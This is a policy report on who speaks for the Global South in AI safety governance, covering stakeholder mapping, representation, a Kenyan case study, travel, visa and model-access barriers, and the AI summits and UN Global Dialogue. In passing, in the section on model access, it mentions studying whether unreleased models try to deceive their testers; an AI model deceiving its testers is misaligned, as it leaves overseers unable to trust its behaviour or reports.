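| Legitimacy | Discretionary | Low |
| Urgency | Demanding | Low |

Here is how five parties to the imagined standard might look to the official who convenes the talks:

- A developer that plans to release a medical model in six weeks is definitive. It can refuse to cooperate, it has an accepted place in the talks, and it needs an answer soon.
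- A government with a large market is dominant. It could bar models that fail the tests, but it has no deadline.
- A chip supplier is dormant. It could put pressure on the developers, but it has no particular business with clinics and no reason to hurry.
- A group of hackers that threatens to publish a stolen model unless the drafters drop the standard is dangerous.
- Patients at a clinic that will start using the model next month, in a language nobody has tested, are dependent. They have a good claim and little time, but no means of making anyone listen.

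Under the model, the patients and the large government are equally salient because each has two attributes. A busy convenor is unlikely to see them as equal, because someone drawing up invitations naturally asks who could wreck the process, and every party on the list except the patients could. Some planning guides make this worse. A common tool, the power–interest grid, sorts people by how much they can affect a project and how much they care about it, and planners who follow it merely keep the weak but interested ones "informed".

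The model's creators pointed out that people living beside a nuclear plant on the verge of meltdown have a serious claim but may not know it. Patients who have never heard of the draft standard are in a similar position. They may not complain, and a convenor who waits for people to come forward will conclude that they do not mind.

A convenor can also easily misuse the model by taking its description of whom managers notice as advice on whom to invite. All three attributes are the manager's perceptions. Khurram and colleagues reviewed 57 articles on the model and observe that managers can overestimate or underestimate stakeholders, and that research has hardly studied this. Legitimacy is a particular problem for disempowered polities. South Africa's apartheid government regarded the African National Congress as illegitimate, and a convenor who adopted that view would have left out the party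 that most South Africans later voted for.

The model is more useful for finding parties that have legitimacy and urgency but little power, and then asking who could lend them some. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, Alaskan residents had urgent claims that they could not enforce themselves, and the state government and the courts took up their cause. A health ministry might do the same for the patients by refusing to buy untested AI models.

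### What it means to speak for others

Elections usually decide who may speak for a group, but they help little when the group has no vote or its elected government has never considered the subject. The political theorist Michael Saward therefore looks at what people do when they present someone as a representative. *The Representative Claim* (Saward 2006) divides a claim to represent into five parts: a maker presents a subject to an audience as standing for an object, which is related to a referent.

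For example, in February 2025 the Brookings Institution held a webinar, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), with contributors to Okolo's series on the Global Majority. Okolo, who moderated, introduced Grace Chege, a junior research scholar at the ILINA Program, as "representing Africa". Okolo was the maker of that claim and Chege was the subject. The object was the idea of Africa as a place with shared concerns about AI safety that one researcher could explain. The referent was the actual continent, with about 1.5 billion people, and the audience was the people watching the webinar.

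The difference between object and referent matters most. In Saward's account, anyone who claims to represent a group also has to describe it, and any description is selective. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, whom Okolo introduced as representing Oceania, told the same webinar that the AI safety movement wants to control future systems, and added, "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage." Many people in the Pacific may agree. Others may worry about both present damage and future systems, or mainly want cheaper internet access, but the word "we" includes them too. Chege's talk was more cautious and was mostly about the obstacles African safety researchers face.

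Saward adds that an audience can always "read back" a claim, which means disputing it and asking who gave the speaker the right to make it. This check works only if the people being described are listening. A minister who misdescribes farmers on local radio will hear from farmers. If the minister says the same thing in English at a summit, the audience is diplomats, who have no way of knowing that it is wrong. Saward also warns that a claim can silence the people it describes, since their supposed representative has already spoken. But the claim also draws attention to them and gives them something to object to.

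In her 1991 essay *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff argued that a speaker's social position affects how listeners take their words, so a privileged person who speaks for a less privileged group can reinforce the group's low standing, even with good intentions. She still thought people should sometimes speak for others, because silence can be a way to avoid responsibility and the people concerned sometimes cannot speak safely. She wanted speakers to examine why they feel the urge to speak, how their position shapes what they say, who they are accountable to, and what effect their words are likely to have.

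Alcoff's questions are mainly for the speaker to answer, so a convenor needs something easier to check from outside. A fairly good test is to compare the people a speaker claims to represent with the people who could remove the speaker. These are the same people in a union with honest elections, but they may be entirely different in a charity that depends on one foundation's grants. *Self-Authorized Representatives* notes that international bodies increasingly include non-governmental organisations in their decisions, and calls for criteria to judge which of these organisations can legitimately claim to speak for groups such as women or peasant farmers.

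### Comparing the candidates

The usual candidates have quite different strengths. The ratings below are rough, and a particular ministry or union could easily be an exception.

| Speaker | Mandate | Knowledge | Independence | Risk of reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | Formal; weak where elections are not free | Law and budgets, often less about daily use | None from the government | Low, except for officials who dissent |
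| Regional body | Indirect, through member governments | Shared interests, less about any one place | Limited by members and donors | Low |
| Local researchers | None, unless a group chose them | Often strong, but in a narrow field | Depends on who pays | Moderate where the state controls universities |
| Union of data workers | Strong, for its members | First-hand, on how companies prepare training data | Good from government; members' jobs depend on companies | High: dismissal or blacklisting |
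| Community group | Strong if members choose the leaders | First-hand, on harm and local life | Often depends on grants | High where police target critics |
| Diaspora | Usually weak | Often technical; may be out of date about home | Good from the home government | Low for the speaker, higher for relatives |

A mandate also covers only certain subjects. A union of data workers can say with authority what its members want on pay or on the violent material they have to read. But its leaders have no more right than anyone else to speak for the members on medical translation unless the members have discussed it.

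Independence is hard to judge from a job title. Chege told the Brookings webinar that frontier companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release, and sometimes who gets access, which leaves African safety researchers dependent on them. A researcher at a respected university who takes no money from a company could still have reasons to avoid annoying it.

The choice of speaker also depends on what the speaker is there to do. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, proposes three roles for people from the Global South in AI governance: challenging bodies that exclude others, supplying expertise on local risks, and offering alternative ways to govern. A union may be better at challenging a forum than a ministry that wants to be invited back. Governments can still contribute more than votes, and Png warns against sidelining state bodies such as Sierra Leone's Directorate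 of Science, Technology and Innovation.

Organisers could avoid some of these problems by not calling everyone a representative. A nurse who has seen a translation go wrong can speak as a witness, without claiming to speak for nurses. Organisers need a representative only when they want to know what a group wants or will accept. Where no credible representative exists, they may do better to ask a random sample of ordinary people.

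### A procedure for mapping stakeholders

Most of the work comes down to asking about claims before asking about power. A convenor could proceed like this:

1. Write down the decision in one sentence, with the options, the date and the people who will take it.
2. For each option, list everyone who would end up better or worse off than now.
3. Rank these groups by how serious the harm could be and how easily they could avoid it. Ignore their influence for the time being.
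4. Split any group whose members want different things or speak different languages.
5. For each group near the top, list possible speakers. Find out who chose them, who pays them, who could remove them and what might happen to them if they spoke.
6. Ask some members of the group, away from the proposed speaker, whether they know and accept this person.
7. Now add the parties whose cooperation the decision needs, and look for an ally among them for each group that has no power.
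8. Publish the list, including the groups for which nobody suitable turned up, and invite objections.

Dividing a broad group into smaller ones is easy to skip, but it often changes the result. *Integrating Caribbean realities into global AI safety policies* (Ramlal, 2025) describes a region where AI could replace call-centre workers, where Creole languages often lack standard spelling or large digital collections of text, and where skilled people leave for better jobs abroad. A call-centre worker there may want AI introduced more slowly. A linguist may want companies to collect more Creole text, while a community that fears exploitation may want them to stop collecting it. One representative for the whole Caribbean cannot speak for all these views.

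### The procedure in Kenya

Kenya is a useful test case because it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes and has many organisations that work on AI. Suppose the network asks for Kenyan views on whether a standard should require developers to test medical models in every language that patients speak, or only in the top thirty.

Swahili would probably make the top thirty languages, but Turkana and Somali would not, so the people with most to lose are patients in the north who read neither English nor Swahili well. They include refugees in the camps at Kakuma and Dadaab, who cannot vote in Kenya, so Kenyan politicians have little reason to please them. Clinical officers, who treat patients at many rural clinics without a doctor, also have a serious stake because they may get the blame for a mistranslation. Patients of Penda Health, a Nairobi clinic chain that was using an OpenAI model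 to check clinicians' decisions by 2025, are closer to the technology, but they come lower on the list because many of them could read the result or ask someone who can.

The Turkana and Garissa county health departments have a better claim to speak for the clinics than the Ministry of Health does, because Kenya's 2010 constitution gave most health services to the 47 counties, which puts the county departments closer to the clinics. The ministry still matters because it sets national policy. The Kenya Bureau of Standards matters too, because it published a draft code of practice for AI in 2024 and could turn an international standard into a Kenyan one.

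The Kenya Union of Clinical Officers is the obvious speaker for the clinical officers, since its members can vote its leaders out. Finding a speaker for the patients is harder. NEPHAK, a national network of people living with HIV, is a promising candidate because its members depend on clinics and medicine labels. The convenor should ask how many of them live in the north and whether those members helped choose the speaker. KELIN, a group of health-rights lawyers, could explain what a patient can do after a mistake, but its lawyers would attend as experts rather than as patients' representatives. Friends of Lake Turkana, a community organisation that has campaigned over land and water, does not specialise in health, but it knows the area and could help arrange a meeting in Lodwar, the county capital. None of these bodies speaks for the refugees, so the convenor would have to approach groups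 that refugees run in the camps.

Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language tools for African languages, could say what a decent test in Turkana would require. The ILINA Program and the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law at Strathmore University could help with the drafting. Regional bodies such as the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, could help find other countries with the same problem. Kenyan doctors abroad might read the draft, though they no longer depend on the clinics.

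In 2023, more than 150 people who had moderated content or labelled data for AI systems voted in Nairobi to form the African Content Moderators Union. Kenya also has a Data Labelers Association. Members of both groups know how companies check a model's answers and how much can go wrong. They would also gain work if developers had to test in more languages. This interest is no reason to exclude them, but the other participants should know about it. The convenor should let them give evidence anonymously, because moderators who sued Meta in 2023 alleged that its new contractor had blacklisted them.

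Speakers also face a general risk of reprisal. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights counted 82 abductions between June and December 2024, after mass protests against the government. Language testing is uncontroversial enough that a speaker would probably be safe, but work on a standard for police use of AI would require much more care with names and recordings.

With only four seats for Kenyans, a reasonable choice might be a Turkana or Garissa county health official, a clinical officer from the north, a patient chosen by other patients, and a refugee from one of the camps. The ministry, the Bureau of Standards and the researchers could comment in writing, which they are used to doing. Finally, someone should read the delegation's main points aloud in Turkana at a clinic in Lodwar and ask the people waiting whether they agree, since they would never hear these points at an international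 meeting.

### How the choice of speakers goes wrong

The most common mistake is probably to let professionals in the capital speak for everyone else. Kenya's ministries, regulators, universities and data workers' groups are nearly all in Nairobi, so a visitor could find enough people for a conference in two days without meeting anyone who depends on a clinic in Turkana. Png cites a description of "Norths in the geographic South", and a Nairobi lawyer may well have more in common with a lawyer in London than with a Turkana herder. Language also affects who takes part. Maia Levy Daniel told the Brookings webinar that Spanish has no perfect translation for "AI safety". A call for "AI safety experts" in Latin America will therefore tend to attract people who already follow the debate in English.

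Donors can choose the speakers without meaning to. Suppose a foundation pays for a fellowship on extreme risks, the fellow publishes a paper, and a summit organiser searching for an African author finds it. The organiser assumes the fellow is an independent African voice, which may be true. But another researcher who wanted to study welfare algorithms found no funding and published nothing, so the organiser never hears of them. When donors prefer to fund work on present harms, researchers who study extreme risks are overlooked in the same way. Ramlal calls for sustained funds that do not depend on outsiders' agendas. Until such funds exist, a donor that wants to hear from a group could give it the travel money and let it decide whom to send.

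Organisers also tend to invite the same people again. Ramlal spoke for the Caribbean at the Brookings webinar and mentioned having served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, sat on the same body. Both are sensible people to ask, so an organiser with three weeks to find a speaker picks one of them because they have done it before. That appearance makes the person easier to find, and the next organiser does the same. After a few rounds, people treat one lecturer's opinions as the Caribbean position, and colleagues who might disagree have had no practice at international meetings. Organisers could compare each draft speaker list with those of the last three meetings, and ask anyone who appears on all of them to suggest someone who has never attended.

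## What keeps people out: money, visas, staff, language and access to models

A county health official with a good claim to speak about AI safety still has to get to the meeting, follow the discussion and tell the others something they do not already know. In *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, a set of proposals from the youth organisation Encode, Podar, Baffour and colleagues give three possible reasons why governments from the Global South missed the first AI safety summits. The hosts may not have invited them, they may have lacked the staff and money to contribute, or the agenda may have left out their concerns. Travel money helps only with the second problem, and even then it is much easier to buy flights with it than to get visas or expertise.

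### One delegate from Dakar to Geneva

The first UN Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on Monday 6 and Tuesday 7 July 2026. The opening ceremony began at 8.20 in the morning, so a delegate from Dakar, Senegal, had to arrive on Sunday. Flying home on Wednesday would mean spending three nights in Geneva.

UN bodies pay their travellers a fixed daily allowance for hotel, meals and small expenses. The International Civil Service Commission's *DSA Circular* (2026) lists $463 for Switzerland in the month it covers, 56% of it for the room. Air fares have no official price, but CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, pays people a lump sum for the journey when they arrive and again when they leave. CERN's *One-way travel as of 01.06.2026* (2026) sets each payment at 976 Swiss francs for Pakistan, 1,053 for Brazil and 1,228 for India.

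| Item | Basis | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | Two one-way payments at CERN's rate for Pakistan (low) or India (high) | 2,400–3,000 |
| Hotel, meals, small expenses | Three days at $463 | 1,389 |
| Visa | Standard adult fee of €90 | about 100 |
| Total | | about 3,900–4,500 |

The flight estimate is probably too high, because Dakar is closer to Geneva than any of those three countries and a return ticket usually costs less than two singles. But the total is in line with what people raise. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan HIV campaigner, found sponsors to cover about $4,000 in flights, visa and hotel costs for a conference in Munich, according to TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025).

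The trip also takes about five days: two at the meeting, two travelling, and roughly one to apply for the visa and collect the passport. A delegate from a Pacific island such as Vanuatu might need two days to travel each way.

A government that cares about the subject can usually find $4,500, but for a community group this is a lot of money, roughly twice Senegal's yearly economic output per person. Participants will also have to pay again to attend the second Dialogue in May 2027, which will be in New York, where the daily allowance is $590. Moving meetings to the Global South does not always save much. The daily allowance is $200 in Kigali, but in Barbados, which hosted the November 2026 summit, it is $450, almost as much as in Geneva.

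Some hotel discounts in Geneva are open only to organisations already based there. For the year to March 2026, CAGI (2025), a welcome centre for the city's international community, listed reduced rates reserved for local UN organisations and permanent missions.

### Who paid for travel to the first Global Dialogue

Before the Dialogue, the Centre for Communication Governance's *MAP-AI oral input into the Global Dialogue stakeholder consultation* warned that civil society and academic groups from the Global Majority have little money, and asked the organisers to plan for this. The organisers did set up travel support. As the United Nations' *FAQ* explains, the Digital Cooperation Fund and the Dialogue's secretariat ran a global call for participants from developing countries, and the secretariat chose among those who were eligible. The money and help in kind came from voluntary contributors,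 of which the UN lists four:

- the ASEAN Foundation, which belongs to the association of Southeast Asian states
- the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats
- the Heinrich Böll Foundation, its counterpart close to the German Greens
- Slovakia's foreign ministry

The resolution that created the Dialogue requires the UN to make contributions public. The UN's list names the contributors but not how much they gave or how many people their money paid for. Publishing both numbers would be an easy improvement for 2027.

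At $4,500 per delegate, funding one from each of the 118 states that had joined none of the seven main AI initiatives would cost about $530,000. That is a trivial sum for an industry that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and it is hard to see a good reason for leaving this funding to chance.

Voluntary funding is unpredictable. The UN human rights office runs an older fund that brings officials to Geneva when the Human Rights Council reviews their country's record. In 2024 it received $152,250, which was 41% of the previous year's contributions, according to OHCHR's *Operations of the Voluntary Fund for Participation in the Universal Periodic Review* (2025). Saudi Arabia and China gave more than two-thirds of it. The fund had to draw on its reserves to pay for 14 delegates.

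Small gaps in funding rules can also keep people out. The UN Human Rights Council (2021) offers least developed countries and small island states a separate trust fund that pays for an economy ticket and a daily allowance but not for health insurance. Travellers who need a visa for Switzerland must have travel medical insurance to get one.

### Visas

People who have money for the trip may still be refused a visa. The German authorities refused Linda's three or four days before the conference, too late to appeal, when sponsors had already committed $4,000. Switzerland belongs to the Schengen area, the group of European countries with a common short-stay visa. Africans spent about €60 million on rejected Schengen applications in 2024, according to a TimesLIVE report on an analysis by the LAGO Collective, a British research group.

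Schengen visa refusal rates vary greatly by nationality. Switzerland refused 12.5% of all 619,323 applications it received in 2025, according to the table in AXA's *EU Compliant Travel Insurance is Mandatory for Schengen Visa Applicants*. *Schengen visa rejection rates 2025* (2026), from the commercial comparison site HelloSafe, gives refusal rates across the whole Schengen area of 51.9% for Senegal and 53.4% for Burundi, compared with 4.6% for China a year earlier. HelloSafe also estimates that each refused application costs €185 on average, about twice the visa fee.

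These rates cover tourists and family visitors as well as conference delegates. An official with a government passport and a formal letter from the ministry probably has a much better chance of getting a visa than a student or a campaigner, so visas are likely to reduce attendance from civil society more than from governments.

Figures for AI meetings are scarcer and older. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, met in Canada in 2018 and 2019. The Logic's *Researchers still waiting on visas for one of the world's largest AI* quotes an MIT professor's complaint that doctoral students due to present their work in 2018 had waited more than two months for visas. The next year, the organisers gave the Canadian immigration department a list of the people they had invited. Even so, about 30 people hoping to attend the Black in AI workshop, mostly from African countries, were initially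 refused visas, according to a BBC report on Citi Newsroom. NeurIPS did not know the total, because embassies around the world decide separately. The refusal rate cannot be calculated without the number of applicants, but the refusals show that a list from the organisers is not enough.

Getting a visa can also take longer than the time left after registration. Registration for the Global Dialogue stayed open until 25 June, 11 days before it began, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Application for Schengen visa and procedure* (2026) gives applicants in Mali a usual decision time of up to 15 days, but some decisions take longer. Consulting other Schengen states, which is required for some nationalities, can take up to 14 days. Anyone who needed a visa and registered on the last day was therefore almost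 certainly too late. People can apply up to six months ahead, but that helps only those who know early enough that they have the money to go.

Conference organisers can reduce visa barriers. The International AIDS Society has moved its conference to a different host city each time since 2023, after visa problems kept many delegates away from Canada. NeurIPS met in both San Diego and Mexico City in 2025, but its *Visa Information 2025* (2025) told participants to buy a ticket before requesting a visa invitation letter. They could cancel if they were refused a visa, but they had to find the money first.

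Sanctions are harder to avoid, because a travel grant does not change the legal position of researchers in sanctioned countries. In March 2026 NeurIPS apologised for confusion over a policy connected with US sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* describes an earlier case, in which US authorities wanted journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. The demand, which they dropped in 2004, affected researchers in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, among others.

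### Staff

Delegations from 163 countries came to the Global Dialogue, so most governments can evidently send someone to Geneva. But a delegate who comes alone had to choose among 12 official sessions and 59 side events in two days. On Monday afternoon, the session on AI's opportunities and implications ran at the same time as the one on bridging AI divides, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Many poor countries would have wanted to attend both.

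A small state may realistically be able to send only one delegate from its capital. The UN fund for human rights reviews pays for one official per state, and some eligible states have no permanent mission in Geneva with diplomats who could attend a second meeting at the same time.

The work starts long before the flight. A government that wanted to use every opening at the Dialogue had to meet these deadlines in 2026:

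- 30 April: send a written submission
- 28 May: propose a minister or someone more senior to help lead a session
- 23 June: enter any project for the UN's showcase of partnerships
- 25 June: register the delegation

There were also thematic, regional and online consultations over eight months. A large foreign ministry can assign a team to this work. In a ministry with only two people working on AI, those two also have to write the national strategy, advise on purchases and answer parliament. When one of them spends a week on the Geneva meeting, the other has to cover everything else.

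A donor can pay for a third post, but the ministry still has to find someone who can do the job and wants to stay. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI research talent moves abroad, and companies in the main technology centres can easily pay more than a ministry. Money therefore helps with staffing over years rather than weeks, and some of the people trained with it may leave the country.

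### Languages

The UN has six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Swahili is not among them, and neither is Portuguese, which officials use in Angola, Brazil and Mozambique. People who speak an official language may still have to work in English. Three weeks before the Dialogue, the UN's Spanish page announcing it (United Nations, 2026) had the date in Spanish but the text in English. The Chinese page also had a translated date and English text.

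Translation software can now turn an English announcement into good Spanish in seconds, so language is becoming less of an obstacle for people who only need to read. It remains a bigger obstacle for those who need to argue, because diplomats usually work out difficult wording in small groups without interpreters. A delegate who needs an extra half-minute to find the right phrase can easily lose the point to a more fluent speaker.

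Language also affects who becomes an expert. Okolo and Raji note that many leading universities for AI are in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that universities teach many AI courses in English. A student in Maputo therefore needs good English before starting to learn about AI safety, and those qualified to attend disproportionately come from families that could afford an English-language education.

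### Computing power

Researchers need computing power to check claims about AI for themselves, and little of it is outside the United States and China. The United States alone has almost half of all data centres, according to Okolo and Raji. Training a frontier model is out of reach for nearly every country, but testing an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves, is much cheaper.

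Running a large open-weight model typically requires a server with eight high-end chips. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, a week of continuous testing costs 8 × 3 × 168, or about $4,000, which is about as much as sending one person to Geneva. Researchers can use a data centre abroad, but they need a reliable connection, steady electricity and a way to pay a foreign company in dollars.

Computing power is a weaker excuse for leaving poor countries out of safety research than people often assume. Many safety experiments do take more than a week, and some involve retraining the model, which can multiply the cost. But a modest grant would let a small team produce its own evidence, for example on whether a popular model gives more dangerous medical advice in Wolof than in French.

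### Access to frontier models

No amount of rented computing power lets a researcher test a model that its developer will not share. What an outsider can find out depends on the kind of access:

- With a public product, anyone with an account can look for biased answers, bad translations and some dangerous behaviour.
- With early or restricted access, testers can examine a model before the public gets it, or one that the public never gets.
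- With access to a model's internal workings and training records, researchers can look for the causes of its behaviour, such as training that rewarded it for deceiving people.

Most of the evidence about frontier risks comes from the second and third kinds. Companies run the tests themselves or invite a few outside groups and government institutes to do so. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their new models before release. The companies agreed voluntarily, but they had a strong reason to cooperate with the government that regulates them, and Senegal cannot offer them a comparable one.

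People who can't test a model themselves have to argue from other people's findings. If a company reports that its new model refuses nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon, an official in Dakar can ask whether the testers tried requests in Hausa or Arabic. If the company says they didn't, the official has made a useful point but still doesn't know whether the model is safe in Hausa. If it says they did and found no problems, the official has to take its word. Grace Chege complained of this dependence.

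The companies have a reason to be cautious. Adan and colleagues describe a dual-use dilemma: the ability that helps a defender find a flaw in a bank's software also helps an attacker, so frontier states restrict who can have it. They consider structured access as a compromise, which lets users work with a deployed model under certain conditions but doesn't give them a copy. This protects against theft and some misuse, but the company or its government still chooses who gets access. A country with few people to respond to cyberattacks may gain the most from early warning about a model's hacking abilities, but it may also look like one of the less secure places to send that warning.

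It is hard to say how far restricted releases in 2026 left out institutions in the Global South, because a company that gives a model to selected partners does not have to publish a full list of them, or of those it turned down. Companies will tend to pick large customers, security firms and the governments they deal with most, so exclusion seems likely, but this is an inference from their incentives. Companies could answer the question by publishing the number of recipients in each country, which would reveal very little to an attacker.

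Access matters much more for some arguments than for others. An ordinary account is enough to show that a model mistranslates a medicine label, but it is of little use for showing that an unreleased model tries to deceive its testers. Restricted access therefore pushes researchers from politically weak countries and peoples towards deployment risk, even if they would rather study something else. Some of the difference between African and Western priorities may reflect what each side can test. Programmes that train people in these countries to test models could change this only if companies open their models to the trainees.

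### How the obstacles combine

A university researcher in Dakar who studies AI deception can meet these obstacles one after another. Without early access to new models, the researcher works on older ones, so summit organisers are less interested in the results and invite someone else to speak. The researcher could still attend as an ordinary participant, but has to compete for a travel grant and learns whether it was awarded a month before the meeting. The researcher then applies for a visa late, without a speaker's invitation to support the application.

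Two obstacles can be enough to keep most applicants out. If one applicant in four gets a grant, and consulates refuse visas to half of the recipients, one in eight arrives. A donor who doubles the number of grants will bring in twice as many people, but also pay for twice as many refused visa applications.

| Obstacle | What money can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Travel costs | Cover them fully | Guarantee next year's funds |
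| Visas | Pay fees and legal help | Make a consulate agree |
| Staff | Fund posts and training | Produce experts quickly or make them stay |
| Languages | Pay for interpreters and translation | Give a delegate the ease of a native speaker |
| Computing power | Rent it | Get round sanctions |
| Restricted models | Pay for secure facilities | Make a company share |

Paperwork is another barrier that money does not remove. The United Nations did not admit private individuals to the Dialogue. Each participant needed a passport or national identity document, and those from outside government also needed a signed letter from an organisation. This is a reasonable way to keep order among 3,000 people, but it shuts out a data worker who belongs to no union and whose employer would never sign a letter.

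### Whether remote attendance solves the problem

Joining by video removes most of these costs. Delegates need no flight, hotel or visa, and a small ministry can have a person in every session. Video also makes it easier to listen, since anyone could follow the Global Dialogue on UN Web TV, as CADE noted.

The UN's registration page described the Dialogue as an in-person event, while the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* notice called it hybrid, so a group deciding whether to apply for visas could not easily tell what it would be able to do remotely. Written submissions were a more reliable way to take part, and the UN received 1,532 of them. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* guide recommends them to organisations that cannot travel, but rates the process only "partly open" because civil society faces medium barriers to taking part.

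Time zones are inconvenient even when people can attend online. The opening ceremony began at 2.20 a.m. in Barbados. The Monday afternoon sessions were well timed for Barbados but started at 1 a.m. in Fiji.

Linda attended the Munich conference online after the visa refusal, and pointed out that this takes stable and affordable internet. Okolo and Raji report that 27% of people in low-income countries are online, compared with 37% in Africa and 67% worldwide. Officials and professional campaigners are less affected than these figures suggest, since most have a connection at work. The figures are much more relevant to the Turkana patients and others whom those professionals claim to represent.

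The human rights fund's figures are some evidence that governments prefer to attend in person. The fund paid for 26 delegates in 2019, 10 in 2020 and 3 in 2021, when the pandemic forced much of the UN's work online, and then 19 in 2022. The figures also depend on which countries are due for review, and a free trip to Geneva is attractive in itself. Still, governments that had tried taking part remotely went back to sending people once they could, probably because much of the useful conversation happens outside the sessions.

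Remote attendance works best as an addition to travel. A ministry with money for one ticket could send its most persuasive person to Geneva while a colleague at home watches another session held at the same time and sends questions by phone. This would let the country follow both sessions, but it wouldn't help a researcher who needs access to a model.

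## Government seats at the AI summits and the UN Global Dialogue

Most governments that have discussed AI safety with one another have done so at the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park or at the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva. A seat at either lets a delegate speak, but the delegate's influence depends on who sends the invitations, sets the agenda and writes the closing text, and on whether anyone has to follow that text.

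| | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | The host government chooses | All 193 UN member states may come; other organisations register |
| Agenda | The host government | Two ambassadors, within seven subjects that the General Assembly chose |
| Closing text | The host leads the drafting and governments negotiate | The two ambassadors write a summary |
| Legal force | None, though signing is a political promise | None, and nobody signs |

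*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the summits also have no secretariat, no open process for choosing the next host, and no formal check on whether governments kept their earlier promises. A small ministry has to learn a new procedure for each summit, often at short notice.

### From 28 countries to more than 90

The United Kingdom invited a fairly small group to Bletchley and chose severe risks from frontier AI as the subject. Business Recorder reports that the meeting opened with the publication of an agreement signed by 28 countries and the European Union. Diplomats had therefore settled the wording before most ministers spoke. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were the only African signatories.

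| Summit | Governments that signed | Main subjects of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 28 and the European Union | Severe risks from frontier AI, shared research |
| Seoul, 2024 | 27 and the European Union (ministers' statement) | Thresholds for severe risk, innovation, inclusion |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 | Access, AI in the public interest, work, energy |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 86 at first, later more than 90 | Access, sovereignty, locally relevant innovation |

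Participation did not grow at Seoul. China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not join the ministers' statement, and only ten countries and the European Union signed the separate leaders' declaration. But sixteen companies made what is probably the most specific promise of the summit series. They agreed to set limits on severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model they could not keep within those limits. The promise was voluntary, and the companies set the limits themselves.

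The United States declined to sign at Paris, but a year later both it and China signed the New Delhi declaration, which was much vaguer. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reports that it listed several voluntary initiatives but made no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and that critics thought it too generic to protect the public. Hickok and colleagues welcome the declaration's attention to sovereignty and wider access to AI, but say it falls short on human rights and has no way to track its promises.

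The four summits are weak evidence that adding signatories weakens the text, because the host changed every time and the US government changed too. The United States did not sign the Paris text, which had about thirty fewer signatories than the New Delhi text. The Bletchley declaration was also non-binding, so the later summits mainly lost the focus on frontier risk.

In exchange, poorer countries got a text about subjects they had been asking for, such as computing power and models suited to local needs. The value of this trade depends on whether the voluntary initiatives deliver any of these things. Without a body that tracks the initiatives, a government that signed to get access may find it hard to tell whether they have delivered.

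### Admission to the room, but not to the drafting

Governments gradually let in more people from outside government:

- At Bletchley, few civil society groups took part.
- At Seoul, the leaders met by video, and South Korea held a separate forum for researchers and others on the second day.
- For Paris, the organisers set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders. Their effect varied, and access to the main summit was restricted.
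- For New Delhi, India set up working groups and expert groups, accredited events in advance, put civil society sessions on the main programme and opened the summit to the general public.

Even in New Delhi, the organisers did not let civil society in on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox", in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but still exclude it from setting the agenda and making decisions. They write that the broader participation in New Delhi did little to connect those discussions to the main outcomes.

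The four writers work for the Global Network Initiative, a human rights alliance of companies and other groups, and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi. Both organisations campaign for wider participation, and they held their own event for more than 400 people at the summit, so the writers had a close view but also an interest in the conclusion. Their essay does not trace particular proposals from a working group to the final text, so a few may have been included. But nobody has identified a clause that civil society put into any of the four declarations, and the writers would have had good reason to mention one.

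Governments can also attend without having much influence. In February 2026, Tech Policy Press published an analysis titled *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*. Brazil belongs to the G20 and has a large, experienced diplomatic service. India, the host, is a fellow member of BRICS and had made the Global Majority's needs its theme. If Brazil's ideas were sidelined there, a country like Togo can hardly expect to have more influence just by being invited.

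At the Dialogue's safety session in Geneva five months later, Brazil's delegate called for independent audits, due diligence by governments and companies, and human control over the final decision where AI affects rights or public services, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*. Brazil also wants each state to remain free to write its own rules, with the UN in a central role. The New Delhi declaration addressed sovereignty but was much weaker on the parts of Brazil's list that would constrain companies.

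### How the General Assembly set up the Dialogue

The UN Global Dialogue has a firmer legal basis than the summits. The General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also set up the UN Scientific Panel, whose reports inform the Dialogue. According to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025), the Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alongside a UN conference in Geneva or New York.

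The UN General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue no new money from the regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The Dialogue depends on voluntary contributions and existing UN agency staff.

The President of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs of the Global Dialogue each year. The 2026 co-chairs were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They started at the end of October 2025 and ran the eight months of consultations. Organisations and individuals in every region sent 1,532 written submissions, which the UN has put online.

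The resolution lists seven subjects, and the co-chairs arranged the discussion under four themes:

- the opportunities and wider effects of AI
- bridging AI divides
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how different countries' rules can fit together
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

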